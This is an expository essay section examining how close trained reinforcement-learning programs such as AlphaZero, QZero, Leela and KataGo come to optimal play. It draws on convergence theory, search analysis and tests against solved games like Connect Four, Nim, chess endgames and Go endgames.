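To compare trained networks with the true optimum, we need tasks that are small enough to solve exactly but hard enough to be interesting. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic MDPs based on common tests of reinforcement learning: Atari video games, computer-generated game levels from Procgen, and small grid worlds from MiniGrid. The dataset includes a complete table of states, actions and transitions for each task, which makes it possible to calculate the optimal return exactly.

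They then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO (a policy gradient method) and a deep Q-network. Both found optimal policies in some tasks and failed in others, although every task was a finite MDP where Q-learning with a table would converge under the usual conditions.

The researchers also used each task's table to calculate what existing theory predicted. Earlier bounds on the number of samples didn't predict well which tasks the networks solved. A simpler property did much better. The networks tended to succeed when an agent could play optimally by picking the action that would do best if all later moves were random, and tended to fail when it couldn't.

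The three-cell corridor has this property. If all later moves are random, going right from cell 2 is worth about 0.67 and going left about 0.39, so the values under random play are enough to identify right as the better direction.

In another task, the agent can either take a reward of 0.5 immediately or enter a maze. To earn a reward of 1 in the maze, it must choose correctly between two doors ten times in a row, and one mistake ends the task with no reward. Without discounting, entering the maze is optimal. But an agent that moves at random in the maze succeeds on average only once in 1,024 attempts, so entering looks much worse than taking the 0.5.

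A longer lookahead can fix this. If the agent considers every sequence of its next 11 moves, it finds the one that enters the maze and gets every door right. With a lookahead of nine moves, the best sequence leaves two doors to random choice, so the agent values it at only 0.25 and takes the 0.5 instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called the *effective horizon*. It is roughly the number of moves an agent has to look ahead to find the best action, if it judges the positions at the end of its search by playing on at random. The measure also accounts for how many random games it takes to tell good positions from bad ones. They proved that a simple algorithm based on this kind of search needs at most about

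T² × A^H

samples, where T is the length of an episode, A the number of actions and H the effective horizon. With four actions, raising H from 3 to 10 increases A^H from 64 to about a million. An episode can be long and still have a short effective horizon, which helps to explain why networks solve some long tasks easily.

Bounds based on the effective horizon matched the performance of both algorithms more closely than the earlier bounds did. They also predicted the effects of extra rewards that guide the agent and of starting exploration from a trained policy instead of random moves.

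In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2024), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with random outcomes. Their algorithm explores at random, fits values to the data it collects, and looks only a few steps beyond the random policy. They proved that it efficiently solves tasks with a short effective horizon if the fitting method predicts well on new examples similar to its training data, as neural networks usually do. The result gives a reason for neural networks' success that doesn't require accurate values in every state.

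BRIDGE measures the return an agent earns from a task's normal starting point, so an optimal score doesn't rule out bad choices in states that the agent's policy never reaches. In a game, the opponent can lead the agent into those states.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Language models usually begin reinforcement learning with a policy already trained on large amounts of text. If that policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of producing a success to reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that trained models were more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but that the starting models solved more problems overall when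 allowed many attempts at each. They concluded that the training they studied mostly made existing solutions more likely. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), after training a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. Their model solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in many attempts. The two results are compatible, because longer training can build new solutions from smaller successes, and a finite number of failures doesn't prove that the starting model could never have succeeded. Neither study shows that the trained models reached an optimal policy.

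## Does learning by self-play lead to unbeatable play?

The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes an environment that doesn't change. If that environment contains a fixed opponent, Q-learning converges to a best response to that opponent. Another player may beat this policy easily, as in the game of taking one or two stones from a pile of four.

In self-play the opponent is the program itself, so it changes with every update and the single-agent theorem no longer applies. Other theorems cover games, but their conditions are hard to meet in a game as large as Go.

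### Learning to expect the best reply

One remedy is to change the target. *Minimax-Q*, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, adapts Q-learning to two-player zero-sum games. If the players move in turn and each table entry gives the value for the player about to move, the target becomes

r − γ × max Q(s′, b)

The maximum is the next position's value to the opponent, so the minus sign converts it into a value for the player who has just moved. The target uses the opponent's best reply according to the table, whatever the opponent actually plays. For example, if a player takes two stones from a pile of four, two remain, and the opponent's highest entry is 1, for taking both. With γ = 1, the target is therefore −1, even if the training opponent always takes one stone.

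For γ below 1, the reasoning behind the single-agent proof still applies, because the minus sign doesn't change the size of any error. Csaba Szepesvári and Littman proved in 1996 that this form of Q-learning converges when the number of states is finite, as Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020) recount in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*. The program must still try every move in every position infinitely often, including replies that its usual opponent would never choose.

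A program that stops training early can get a weaker guarantee. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) proposes a way of exploring that protects the program against a chosen set of opponents, even if training ends before it has explored every position. An opponent outside that set may still beat the program.

### Going round in circles

A simpler way to train by self-play is to make each new version learn to beat the one before it. In rock-paper-scissors, this never settles. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so anyone who compared only consecutive versions would wrongly conclude that play kept improving.

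*Fictitious play*, which George Brown published in 1951, avoids this by making each new version a best response to the average of all earlier versions. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors this way, starting with rock and keeping its current choice when two are tied. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The last column below gives the average score of a best response to the mixture of all versions so far:

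| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 21.7% | 32.6% | 45.7% | 0.13 |
| 1,306 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 0.023 |
| 14,554 | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.0% | 0.007 |

The mixture approaches one third of each, which nobody can beat on average. But the individual versions keep cycling, and by the last row the program plays the same choice nearly 300 times before it switches. An opponent who knew the latest version would win every game against it. To benefit from Robinson's theorem, the program would have to pick one of its past versions at random before each game. It would also have to compute an exact best response in every round, which in Go would take a search through the whole game.

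DeepMind's programs differed in how they used earlier versions of themselves. AlphaGo's policy trained against randomly chosen earlier versions (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). This resembles fictitious play, except that the new versions were not exact best responses to the earlier ones. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes two later methods. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, generated its training games with the best version so far and replaced that version only when a new one won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest version. Neither method would stop the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, because every new version wins 100% of its games against the last and would therefore pass the test.

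### Why Go need not cycle

In a deterministic game with perfect information, self-play can perfect the last moves of a game first. Suppose each new version picks the best move in *every* position, assuming that both players will continue as the previous version would. After one round, the program plays perfectly wherever the game must end on the next move, because the rules alone decide the result. After two rounds, it plays perfectly wherever at most two moves remain, because the version it assumes will finish the game already plays the last move perfectly. Later rounds keep the play in these positions perfect. A pile of four stones lasts at most four moves, so four rounds are enough for perfect play.

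Rock-paper-scissors has no such starting point. Both players choose at the same time, so the value of each choice depends on what the other player is doing now.

The argument fails if some positions stop getting updates. Suppose the program has learned the perfect opening move from a pile of four, which is to take one stone, and as second player it always replies by taking two. The first player then takes the last stone and wins. Without exploration, a pile of two never occurs in self-play, so the program might still take one stone there. An opponent who takes one stone instead of two leaves exactly that pile. If the program then takes one, the opponent takes the last stone and wins.

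### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero replaces the table with a neural network and uses search to produce better moves for the network to learn from. Its training repeats five steps:

1. **Network.** The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, called the *prior*, and an estimate v of the final result.
2. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of future positions one at a time. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the averages of all the moves that led there.
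3. **Self-play.** The program plays both sides. For the first few moves of a game, it picks moves at random in proportion to their *visits*, the number of times the search tried them. After that, it plays the most visited move.
4. **Targets.** For each position in the game, the program stores the search's visit proportions π and the final result z.
5. **Retraining.** The program adjusts the weights to bring v closer to z and the priors closer to π, and then plays new games with the updated network.

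Inside the search, the program chooses the move a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after a, P(s, a) is the prior, N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s, a) counts the visits to the move, and c sets how much the search explores.

The value targets come from the program's own games. Dean, writing about AlphaGo, points out that a value should ideally show how often a position wins against the best possible opponent, which nobody can measure directly. If both sides in self-play overlook the same winning reply, the network learns to rate the position as safe.

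DeepMind trained AlphaZero for 700,000 updates on 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion positions in total, and used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. AlphaZero then beat a version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40, losing 19 games as White and 21 as Black. A perfect player can lose with only one colour, so losing with both proves that AlphaZero's play wasn't perfect.

In chess, AlphaZero lost none of 100 games from the normal starting position against Stockfish, a leading chess program. But in matches that Silver and colleagues started from common openings, it lost two games as White and seven as Black from one line of the Sicilian Defence. It lost with both colours from the same position, so it didn't play perfectly.

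### What theorists have proved about the search

AlphaZero's search descends from UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. UCT has no priors. Its bonus for a move is proportional to

√( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

The exploration bonus grows without limit for any move the search stops trying, so every move eventually gets another try. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári stated that the probability of choosing a wrong move tends to zero as the search continues, and sketched a proof that works upwards from the end of the tree.

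Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found a gap in the full version of this proof, which they describe in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The proof requires large deviations from the average result to be exponentially rare. That is reasonable for repeated, independent trials, but the results at a position higher in the tree depend on choices lower down, which change as the search learns. Shah and colleagues repaired the argument by using a larger bonus, proportional to

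N(s)^(1/4) / N(s, a)^(1/2)

If the values at the edge of the tree are wrong by at most ε₀, the corrected search reduces the error at the root to δε₀ plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations. δ is below 1 because the theorem assumes discounting. Go has no discount, so in the worst case the error at the root is as large as the network's, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

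AlphaGo Zero's bonus also grows with a power of the number of visits, which Shah and colleagues call "qualitatively similar" to their own. But its exact form differs, so their theorem doesn't cover it. Weichart (2025) writes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that DeepMind presented the rule as a variant of an earlier one but that "a complete proof was never presented".

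A partial justification came later. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit proportions track the solution of a different problem. That problem is to find the move probabilities with the highest average value, minus a penalty for departing from the network's priors. The penalty weakens as visits accumulate. If the solution stays constant during the search, no move's share of the visits differs from it by more than

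(A − 1) / (A + N)

where A is the number of moves and N the number of simulations. With Go's 362 possible moves, including the pass, and the 800 simulations per move that AlphaZero used in training, the bound is 0.31. With a million simulations it is below 0.0004. But the problem uses the search's current value estimates, so a search can track the solution closely and still choose a losing move if those estimates are wrong.

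The search doesn't always improve on the network's own policy. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a rule simpler than the search. Suppose three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Picking a move with these probabilities scores 0.2 on average. A program that has time to examine only the two most probable moves, and plays the better one, always scores 0.

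AlphaZero's rule is more complicated, but Danihelka and colleagues point out that it can also fail if it doesn't visit every move. Their alternative randomly picks moves to examine, using the network's probabilities, and replaces the network's move only with one that has a higher value. This guarantees a policy at least as good as the network's, provided the search evaluates the moves correctly. Danihelka and colleagues add that AlphaZero works well with many simulations, and *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) likewise calls AlphaZero's search extremely successful in practice despite the missing guarantee.

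### How a winning move can go unseen

Older chess programs used minimax search, which has to consider every move because, as Plaat puts it, "behind seemingly harmless moves deep attacks may hide". AlphaZero saves time by largely ignoring moves with low prior probabilities, and its search formula shows how long it may ignore them.

Suppose the search has settled on a move that looks like a certain win, worth 1, and treats an unvisited move as worth 0. The favourite's bonus is close to zero after many visits, so the unvisited move gets its first try when its own bonus makes up the deficit of 1:

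c × P × √N > 1

With c = 1.5 and a prior of 10⁻⁴, √N has to exceed about 6,667, so the first visit comes after about 44 million visits to the position. The number depends on the square of the deficit divided by the prior:

| Prior | First visit if the deficit is 1 | First visit if the deficit is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,400 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 440,000 | 4,400 |
| 0.0001 | 44 million | 440,000 |

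AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second in chess and had a minute per move in its matches, enough to search 4.8 million positions. At that speed, searching 44 million would take more than nine minutes. In a training search of 800 simulations, a move with a deficit of 1 needs a prior of at least 2.4% to get one visit. Positions deeper in the tree get fewer visits, so the threshold there is higher. One visit may not be enough. If the move still looks bad after the first, it gets a second only after about four times as many visits.

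Some programs increase c during the search. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses a value that starts at 2.5 and grows with the logarithm of the number of visits. For a prior of 10⁻⁴ and a deficit of 1, this reduces the wait from 44 million visits to about 2 million.

The search can find a good move even when its prior is low. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, although the network that proposed moves to the search put the chance of a human playing it at only 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search differed in detail from AlphaZero's, but the formula suggests how this can happen. If the favourite is ahead by only 0.01, a move with a prior of 10⁻⁴ gets its first visit after about 4,400 visits, and if it then looks better than the favourite, the search will return to it. The search is more likely to miss a good move when the program is confident in a worse one.

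Training can make such a mistake worse. If the search never visits a move, the move's share of the visits is zero, so retraining lowers its prior further. When neither side plays the move, the final results also seem to confirm the program's mistaken evaluation. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) describe this feedback in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. Their AlphaZero-style programs made at least one mistake in each of 60 Connect Four games.

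### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

AlphaZero adds randomness to its training games to reduce this problem. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) explain the limits of this randomness in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. Before each search, the program mixes random noise into the priors only for the position where it is about to move, so an opponent's surprising reply one move later keeps its low prior. The program also picks moves in proportion to their search visits only near the start of a game, because doing so throughout would fill the training data with weak play.

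Every self-play game begins from the opening position, so unusual positions late in a game remain rare. If reaching a position takes four moves, each of which the program plays one time in a thousand, the position comes up about once in 10¹² games. AlphaZero's training used only 2.9 billion positions, some of them more than once. An opponent who wants to reach the position can play their share of the four moves every time.

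Trudeau and Bowling's alternative, Go-Exploit, starts many training games from stored positions that earlier games or searches reached. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, it learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of training. But it can't start from positions that no earlier game or search has reached.

### Does any theorem cover the whole loop?

The closest result comes from the 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. They studied a loop modelled on AlphaGo Zero, which explores positions, improves their values by search and trains a model on the results. They proved that it converges to optimal values under three conditions:

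- In any position, the search reduces the expected error of the values and move probabilities by a fixed factor.
- When the model learns from a suitable set of positions, its errors in *all* positions remain about as small as the errors in its training data.
- Exploration reaches such a set within a finite expected time.

The largest error then shrinks by a constant factor in each round. If each round halves it, an error of 1 falls below 0.01 after seven rounds.

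Shah and colleagues proved that one version of the loop meets all three conditions. It explores by moving at random, searches with the corrected bonus, and estimates the value of a position by averaging the values of nearby training positions. The theorem assumes discounting and a game whose positions are points in a space with d dimensions, where nearby positions have similar values. To bring the error below ε, this version needs a number of samples of the order of

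1 / ε^(d + 4)

They also proved that in the worst case every method needs at least about 1/ε^(d + 2) samples. If we treated each of Go's 361 points as a dimension, reaching an error of 0.5 would take about 10¹¹⁰ samples. Go also breaks the assumption about nearby positions, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies.

AlphaZero uses a neural network instead of averaging neighbours, and it mostly explores lines it already rates highly. The second condition is the hardest to establish for a network, because that condition requires a limit on the error in every position. According to Shah and colleagues, a complete proof that deep networks generalise "seems beyond the reach of existing techniques". Their theorem gives conditions under which a loop like AlphaZero's would work, but nobody has shown that AlphaZero meets them.

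### QZero

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, January 2026) describes an experiment closer to the original theory. Its program, QZero, learned the full 19×19 game by a form of Q-learning, without human games or tree search. QZero's learning target has the same minus sign as minimax-Q, but it averages over the opponent's likely moves instead of taking the maximum. It also includes a small reward for unpredictable play, and a setting called the *temperature* controls the size of that reward. As the temperature approaches zero, the average approaches the maximum.

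The first three attempts failed because the network came to give every move the same value and never recovered. Its training error still stayed low, which bootstrapping makes possible. If every estimate is 0, the target for every move except the last in a game is also 0, apart from the reward for unpredictability. The estimates then agree with almost all of their targets but are useless for choosing moves. Liu and Wang then added a warm-up stage that trained the network on the final results of games, and all three attempts with it succeeded.

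Training took five months on seven graphics processors. Liu and Wang then tested the network on an online Go server, without any search. Its rank settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur level. They compare its estimated Elo rating with these figures:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| QZero, network alone | 2,000–2,100 |
| AlphaGo, network alone | about 2,200 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
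| Top human professionals | about 3,600–3,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Liu and Wang describe QZero's level as comparable to AlphaGo's, which is true when the two networks play without search. The result is striking for so little hardware, and it shows that Q-learning with a neural network can learn a game as large as Go.

They also write that QZero "learns a Nash equilibrium policy", but this describes the goal of the training better than its result. Newer versions were still steadily improving on older ones when they tested it, and they say that training was "far from convergence". They had planned to lower the temperature near the end of training, but for that reason they never did. With a constant temperature, even a fully converged program would have learned the equilibrium of a slightly different game that also rewards unpredictability.

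QZero departs from the theorem's conditions in other ways. The input to its network includes the stones, any point that the ko rule forbids and whose turn it is, but not whether the opponent has just passed. Two passes in a row end the game, so the same input can require different values for passing. During training, every legal move had a probability of at least 0.00003, so an endless run could keep trying all of them. But a line of play that depends on two moves with this minimum probability comes up about once in a billion tries.

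An equilibrium policy for Go would win every game it played as the colour that wins under perfect play. QZero's rank settled at 5 dan, which means that 5 dan players win about half their games against it.

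## How close to perfect are trained programs where perfect play is known?

In some games and endgames, a computer can work out the true value of any position. Researchers can then count a trained program's mistakes instead of inferring them from its results against other players.

### Proving a result

People have mistaken strong play for a solution before. In 1963 Arthur Samuel's checkers program, a pioneering example of machine learning, won a single game against a capable player. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports that people exaggerated this win until they claimed that checkers was solved.

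Checkers was actually solved in 2007. The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions, as MAA (2007) reports, and Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta had dozens of computers working on it almost continuously from 1989. The team built its program, Chinook, a database of endgames by working backwards from finished games, as IEEE Spectrum describes, so a search forward from the opening only has to reach positions in the database. The proof showed that checkers is a draw, and Chinook can no longer lose. Chinook had lost only narrowly to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992, 15 years before it became provably unbeatable.

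Takizawa's proof that Othello is a draw used estimates to choose which positions to check, but it doesn't depend on those estimates being right. He first listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, treating mirror images as the same, and had the Othello program Edax estimate the result of each. From these he picked 2,587 positions that would together prove the game a draw if their estimates were right. To check them, he had Edax search about 1.5 billion later positions to the end of the game, examining about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total. When an estimate was wrong, he added the true result and worked out which further positions he needed to check.

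A bad guess slows this procedure but can't make its conclusion false. Takizawa couldn't skip positions that looked clearly won, and much of the computing went into those. Some took surprisingly long, perhaps because Edax's estimates have large errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. A trained program may have similar errors, but it acts on its estimates without a proof to correct them.

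Even experts can misjudge how close a program is to perfect. Before researchers solved the board game Awari, people assumed that its two leading programs were almost perfect. The solution showed that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time (Husna and Müller, *Analysing KataGo*, 2025).

### Connect Four

A trained program can play a very small game perfectly. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, and the program quickly learned to draw against a perfect opponent. The paper then compared the network's value estimates with the true values in every legal position and found that the network confidently predicted a loss in some winning positions. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited, and the search kept them from showing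 in play.

Connect Four is much larger, with about 4.5 × 10¹² positions. Players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The first player can force a win, but only by starting in the centre column. The game is strongly solved, and a free solver by Pascal Pons gives the exact value of any position.

In July 2026 Kong and colleagues used this solver to grade the moves of an AlphaZero-style program. They also tested the program on Chomp, a game in which players take bites out of a rectangular grid. For each game and board size, they trained the program three times and had the trained versions play 60 games against themselves. They repeated the experiment with an extra training signal that rewarded the network for giving high probability to the solver's best moves.

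| Game | Plain: games without a mistake | Plain: moves matching solver | With solver labels: games without a mistake | With solver labels: moves matching solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 34 of 60 | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 60 of 60 | 100% |

The Connect Four figures make the program look worse than it is, because the solver's scores also depend on speed. A move counts as a mistake even if it only wins more slowly or loses faster than necessary. In one game that Kong and colleagues print in full, the plain program made eight marked mistakes, of which five changed the result and three changed only the speed.

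The program also made serious mistakes early. Its first came at move 0.867 on average, counting the opening move as 0, so in at least eight of the 60 games it must have opened outside the centre and given up a forced win. With solver labels, the first mistake came between four and five moves later on average.

Kong and colleagues also looked for positions that were lost according to the solver but that the same player went on to win because the opponent didn't take advantage. In Connect Four, this happened in 117 of 814 lost positions (14%) for the plain program. Each such game gives the network a false target for the position's value. Solver labels didn't lower the share, which was 17% with them, perhaps because they teach the network which moves to choose but leave the value targets unchanged.

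This experiment trained each Connect Four program on only 14,000 games and each Chomp program on only 7,000, so the results don't show what a longer run could achieve. Larger Connect Four runs have come closer to perfect play. The open-source project AlphaZero.jl trained a program on 75,000 games and, according to its tutorial, *Training a Connect Four Agent*, counted only mistakes that changed the result. The program made few mistakes that looking 14 moves ahead could have caught, but its openings were still imperfect.

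In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained each program on about 150 million positions, judging by their settings, or roughly 300 times as many as in Kong and colleagues' runs. They had the programs play a perfect solver from 406 openings. Their AlphaZero programs still got a worse result than perfect play in some games with every amount of search they tried, up to 512 simulations per move.

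Boige and colleagues also tested a simpler method that is closer to Q-learning. It trains a network on targets like those of minimax-Q and uses no tree search. The method combines all three elements of the deadly triad, yet none of the 20 runs in Connect Four diverged, nor did any of the 20 in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The researchers suggest that the minus sign in the targets may help, because it turns an overestimate for one player into an underestimate for the other, so the errors may partly cancel.

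The simpler method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in both games. In direct matches it scored slightly worse than AlphaZero with 512 simulations in Connect Four and clearly better on a 7×7 Hex board, although it looked only one move ahead.

Another recent program came close to perfect results when moving first. *Connect Four AlphaZero from Scratch* describes how Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, built an AlphaZero program in three hours on consumer hardware. The program moved first in eight games against Pons's solver and won seven. Since the solver plays perfectly, the program made no mistake that changed the result in those seven games, and at least one in the eighth.

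### Chomp

In Chomp, a player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses. The first player can force a win on any board with more than one square. To see why, suppose the first player takes only the bottom-right square. If that move doesn't win, the second player has a winning reply. But that reply would also have removed the bottom-right square had it been played first, so the first player could have opened with it and left the same position.

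The proof doesn't show which first move wins, but on a square board the winning strategy is simple. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. After that, the first player copies each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, and vice versa. Kong and colleagues' plain program found this strategy. In the sample games they print for 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the first player follows it exactly.

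Nobody knows a comparable rule for rectangular boards in general. On the 9×10 and 10×11 boards, the plain program got the opening move wrong in every game. A win in Chomp counts the same however many moves it takes, so every move marked as a mistake gave up a win. Giving the network the last few positions as well as the current one didn't help.

Solver labels improved the program a lot but didn't make it perfect everywhere. On the 10×11 board it played 60 games without a mistake. When Kong and colleagues started it from 35 positions reached by random moves, it found a winning move in only 29. The 60 games don't prove that it plays perfectly from the starting position either, because the program chose both sides' moves and a different opponent could have replied differently. This kind of training isn't available for a game like full-size Go, because nobody has a solver to provide the labels.

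### Nim

A game can be easy to solve and still hard for a neural network to learn. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing each heap's size in binary and counting the 1s in each column shows which player can win. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

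Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last counts are odd. Taking the whole heap of 9 changes them to 0 and 4, so this move wins.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on this board and on two larger ones, with extra heaps of 11 and 13. They then checked how often the value network identified the winning side:

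| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the network did no better than a coin toss, and its moves were no better than random. Yet a table for this game would fit easily on a phone, and backward induction would fill it in quickly.

Zhou and Riis argue that Nim is hard for networks because partial information about a position is almost useless. If we cover part of a Go board, we can usually still get some idea of who is ahead from the rest, but hiding a few counters in Nim can make it impossible to tell. A network that is only roughly right about the position therefore gets little useful guidance and can provide little to the search.

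Even on the smallest board, the program misjudged some positions. From the starting position, the network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. Zhou and Riis then reduced the heap of 7 to 5, which left heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move is now to reduce the 9 to 2, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to reducing it to 1, which loses. After about 4.2 million simulations, the search had visited the winning move only about nine times. The program nearly always opens by taking the whole heap of 9, so it would rarely reach this position in its own games.

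Zhou and Riis call a player that is perfect from the starting position a "champion", and one that is perfect from every position an "expert". Suppose a Nim board has one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, which leaves an even number of single counters, so the first player will take the last one however both sides play. A champion moving first needs to know only this opening move. An expert also has to know what to do when the heap of 2 remains but some of the others are gone, which requires telling whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

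Zhou and Riis used only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training and couldn't try every network design or setting. They write that they weren't trying to prove AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim.

### Chess endgames

Chess is unsolved, but researchers have solved every endgame with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and recorded the outcome of each position in *tablebases*. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They checked its move in more than 20 million positions with three or four pieces, including every position in these endgames where at least one legal move would worsen the result.

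They tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one from much later, each with and without search. Adding up their results for nine types of endgame gives these totals:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Strong | 47,586 | 714 |

Training removed about 98% of the mistakes the network made without search, and search removed about 98% of the rest. The full program made one mistake in about 29,000 positions. It made none in three-piece or rook-against-rook endgames. More than half of its mistakes came from endgames with a king and a pawn on each side.

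Search corrected the network's mistakes in positions where the win or loss was only a few moves away, and the remaining mistakes were in positions where it was further off. In a few cases, search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. For example, in one winning position the network's first choice was right, but with up to 1,600 simulations the program chose a move that only draws. It settled on the winning move after about 2,700 simulations.

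These figures count only moves that change the result, so a slower win doesn't count as a mistake. A program could pass the test by keeping a winning position without making progress, like the agent that wanders in the corridor when there is no discount. In real chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues don't establish how often Leela would run into this rule.

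Husna and Müller report that some harder endgames, with five pieces, are far beyond even the strongest Leela network with deep search. Zhou and Riis found a position with more pieces, from one of Leela's games, where the opponent could force checkmate in five moves. Leela missed the checkmate after examining more than a million positions, although conventional chess programs typically find it instantly.

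### Go endgames

Some Go endgames can be solved exactly even when they last more than 60 moves. Near the end of a game, safe stones often divide the board into areas that don't affect each other, so a solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results. If there are ten areas with 100 possible positions each, the solver has to analyse only 1,000 positions instead of the whole board's 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations.

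Husna and Müller used a solver of this kind to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Their hardest test was a set of 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play, so losing one point loses the game. They also tested KataGo on versions of these problems with clearer borders between the areas, and on two larger sets of easier positions.

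A move counted as correct if it kept the best possible result. The table shows averages over five runs, with *visits* measuring the amount of search:

| Positions | Number | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Problems with clearer borders | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
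| Positions from perfectly played endgames | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their problems to be difficult, and most have only one or two correct moves, while many positions in the larger sets have between four and ten correct moves. The scores on the original problems therefore don't show how often KataGo makes mistakes in ordinary endgames. The program and networks tested are also older than today's, so current versions may do better.

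More search didn't reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60% of the hard problems. The strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. Husna and Müller suggest that in several of these positions, KataGo found the right move partly by chance.

In one of the original problems, the only winning move is K1. Different searches chose three other moves, all of which lose. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further search went to one of these losing moves. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, including K1.

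Another problem has four winning moves. KataGo chose one of them after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move when it searched longer. Its estimates for the losing moves were also high, so they gave the search little basis for preferring the winning ones. Husna and Müller found that KataGo particularly struggled with long, narrow corridors of similar value. It often made a simple capture when another move was worth slightly more.

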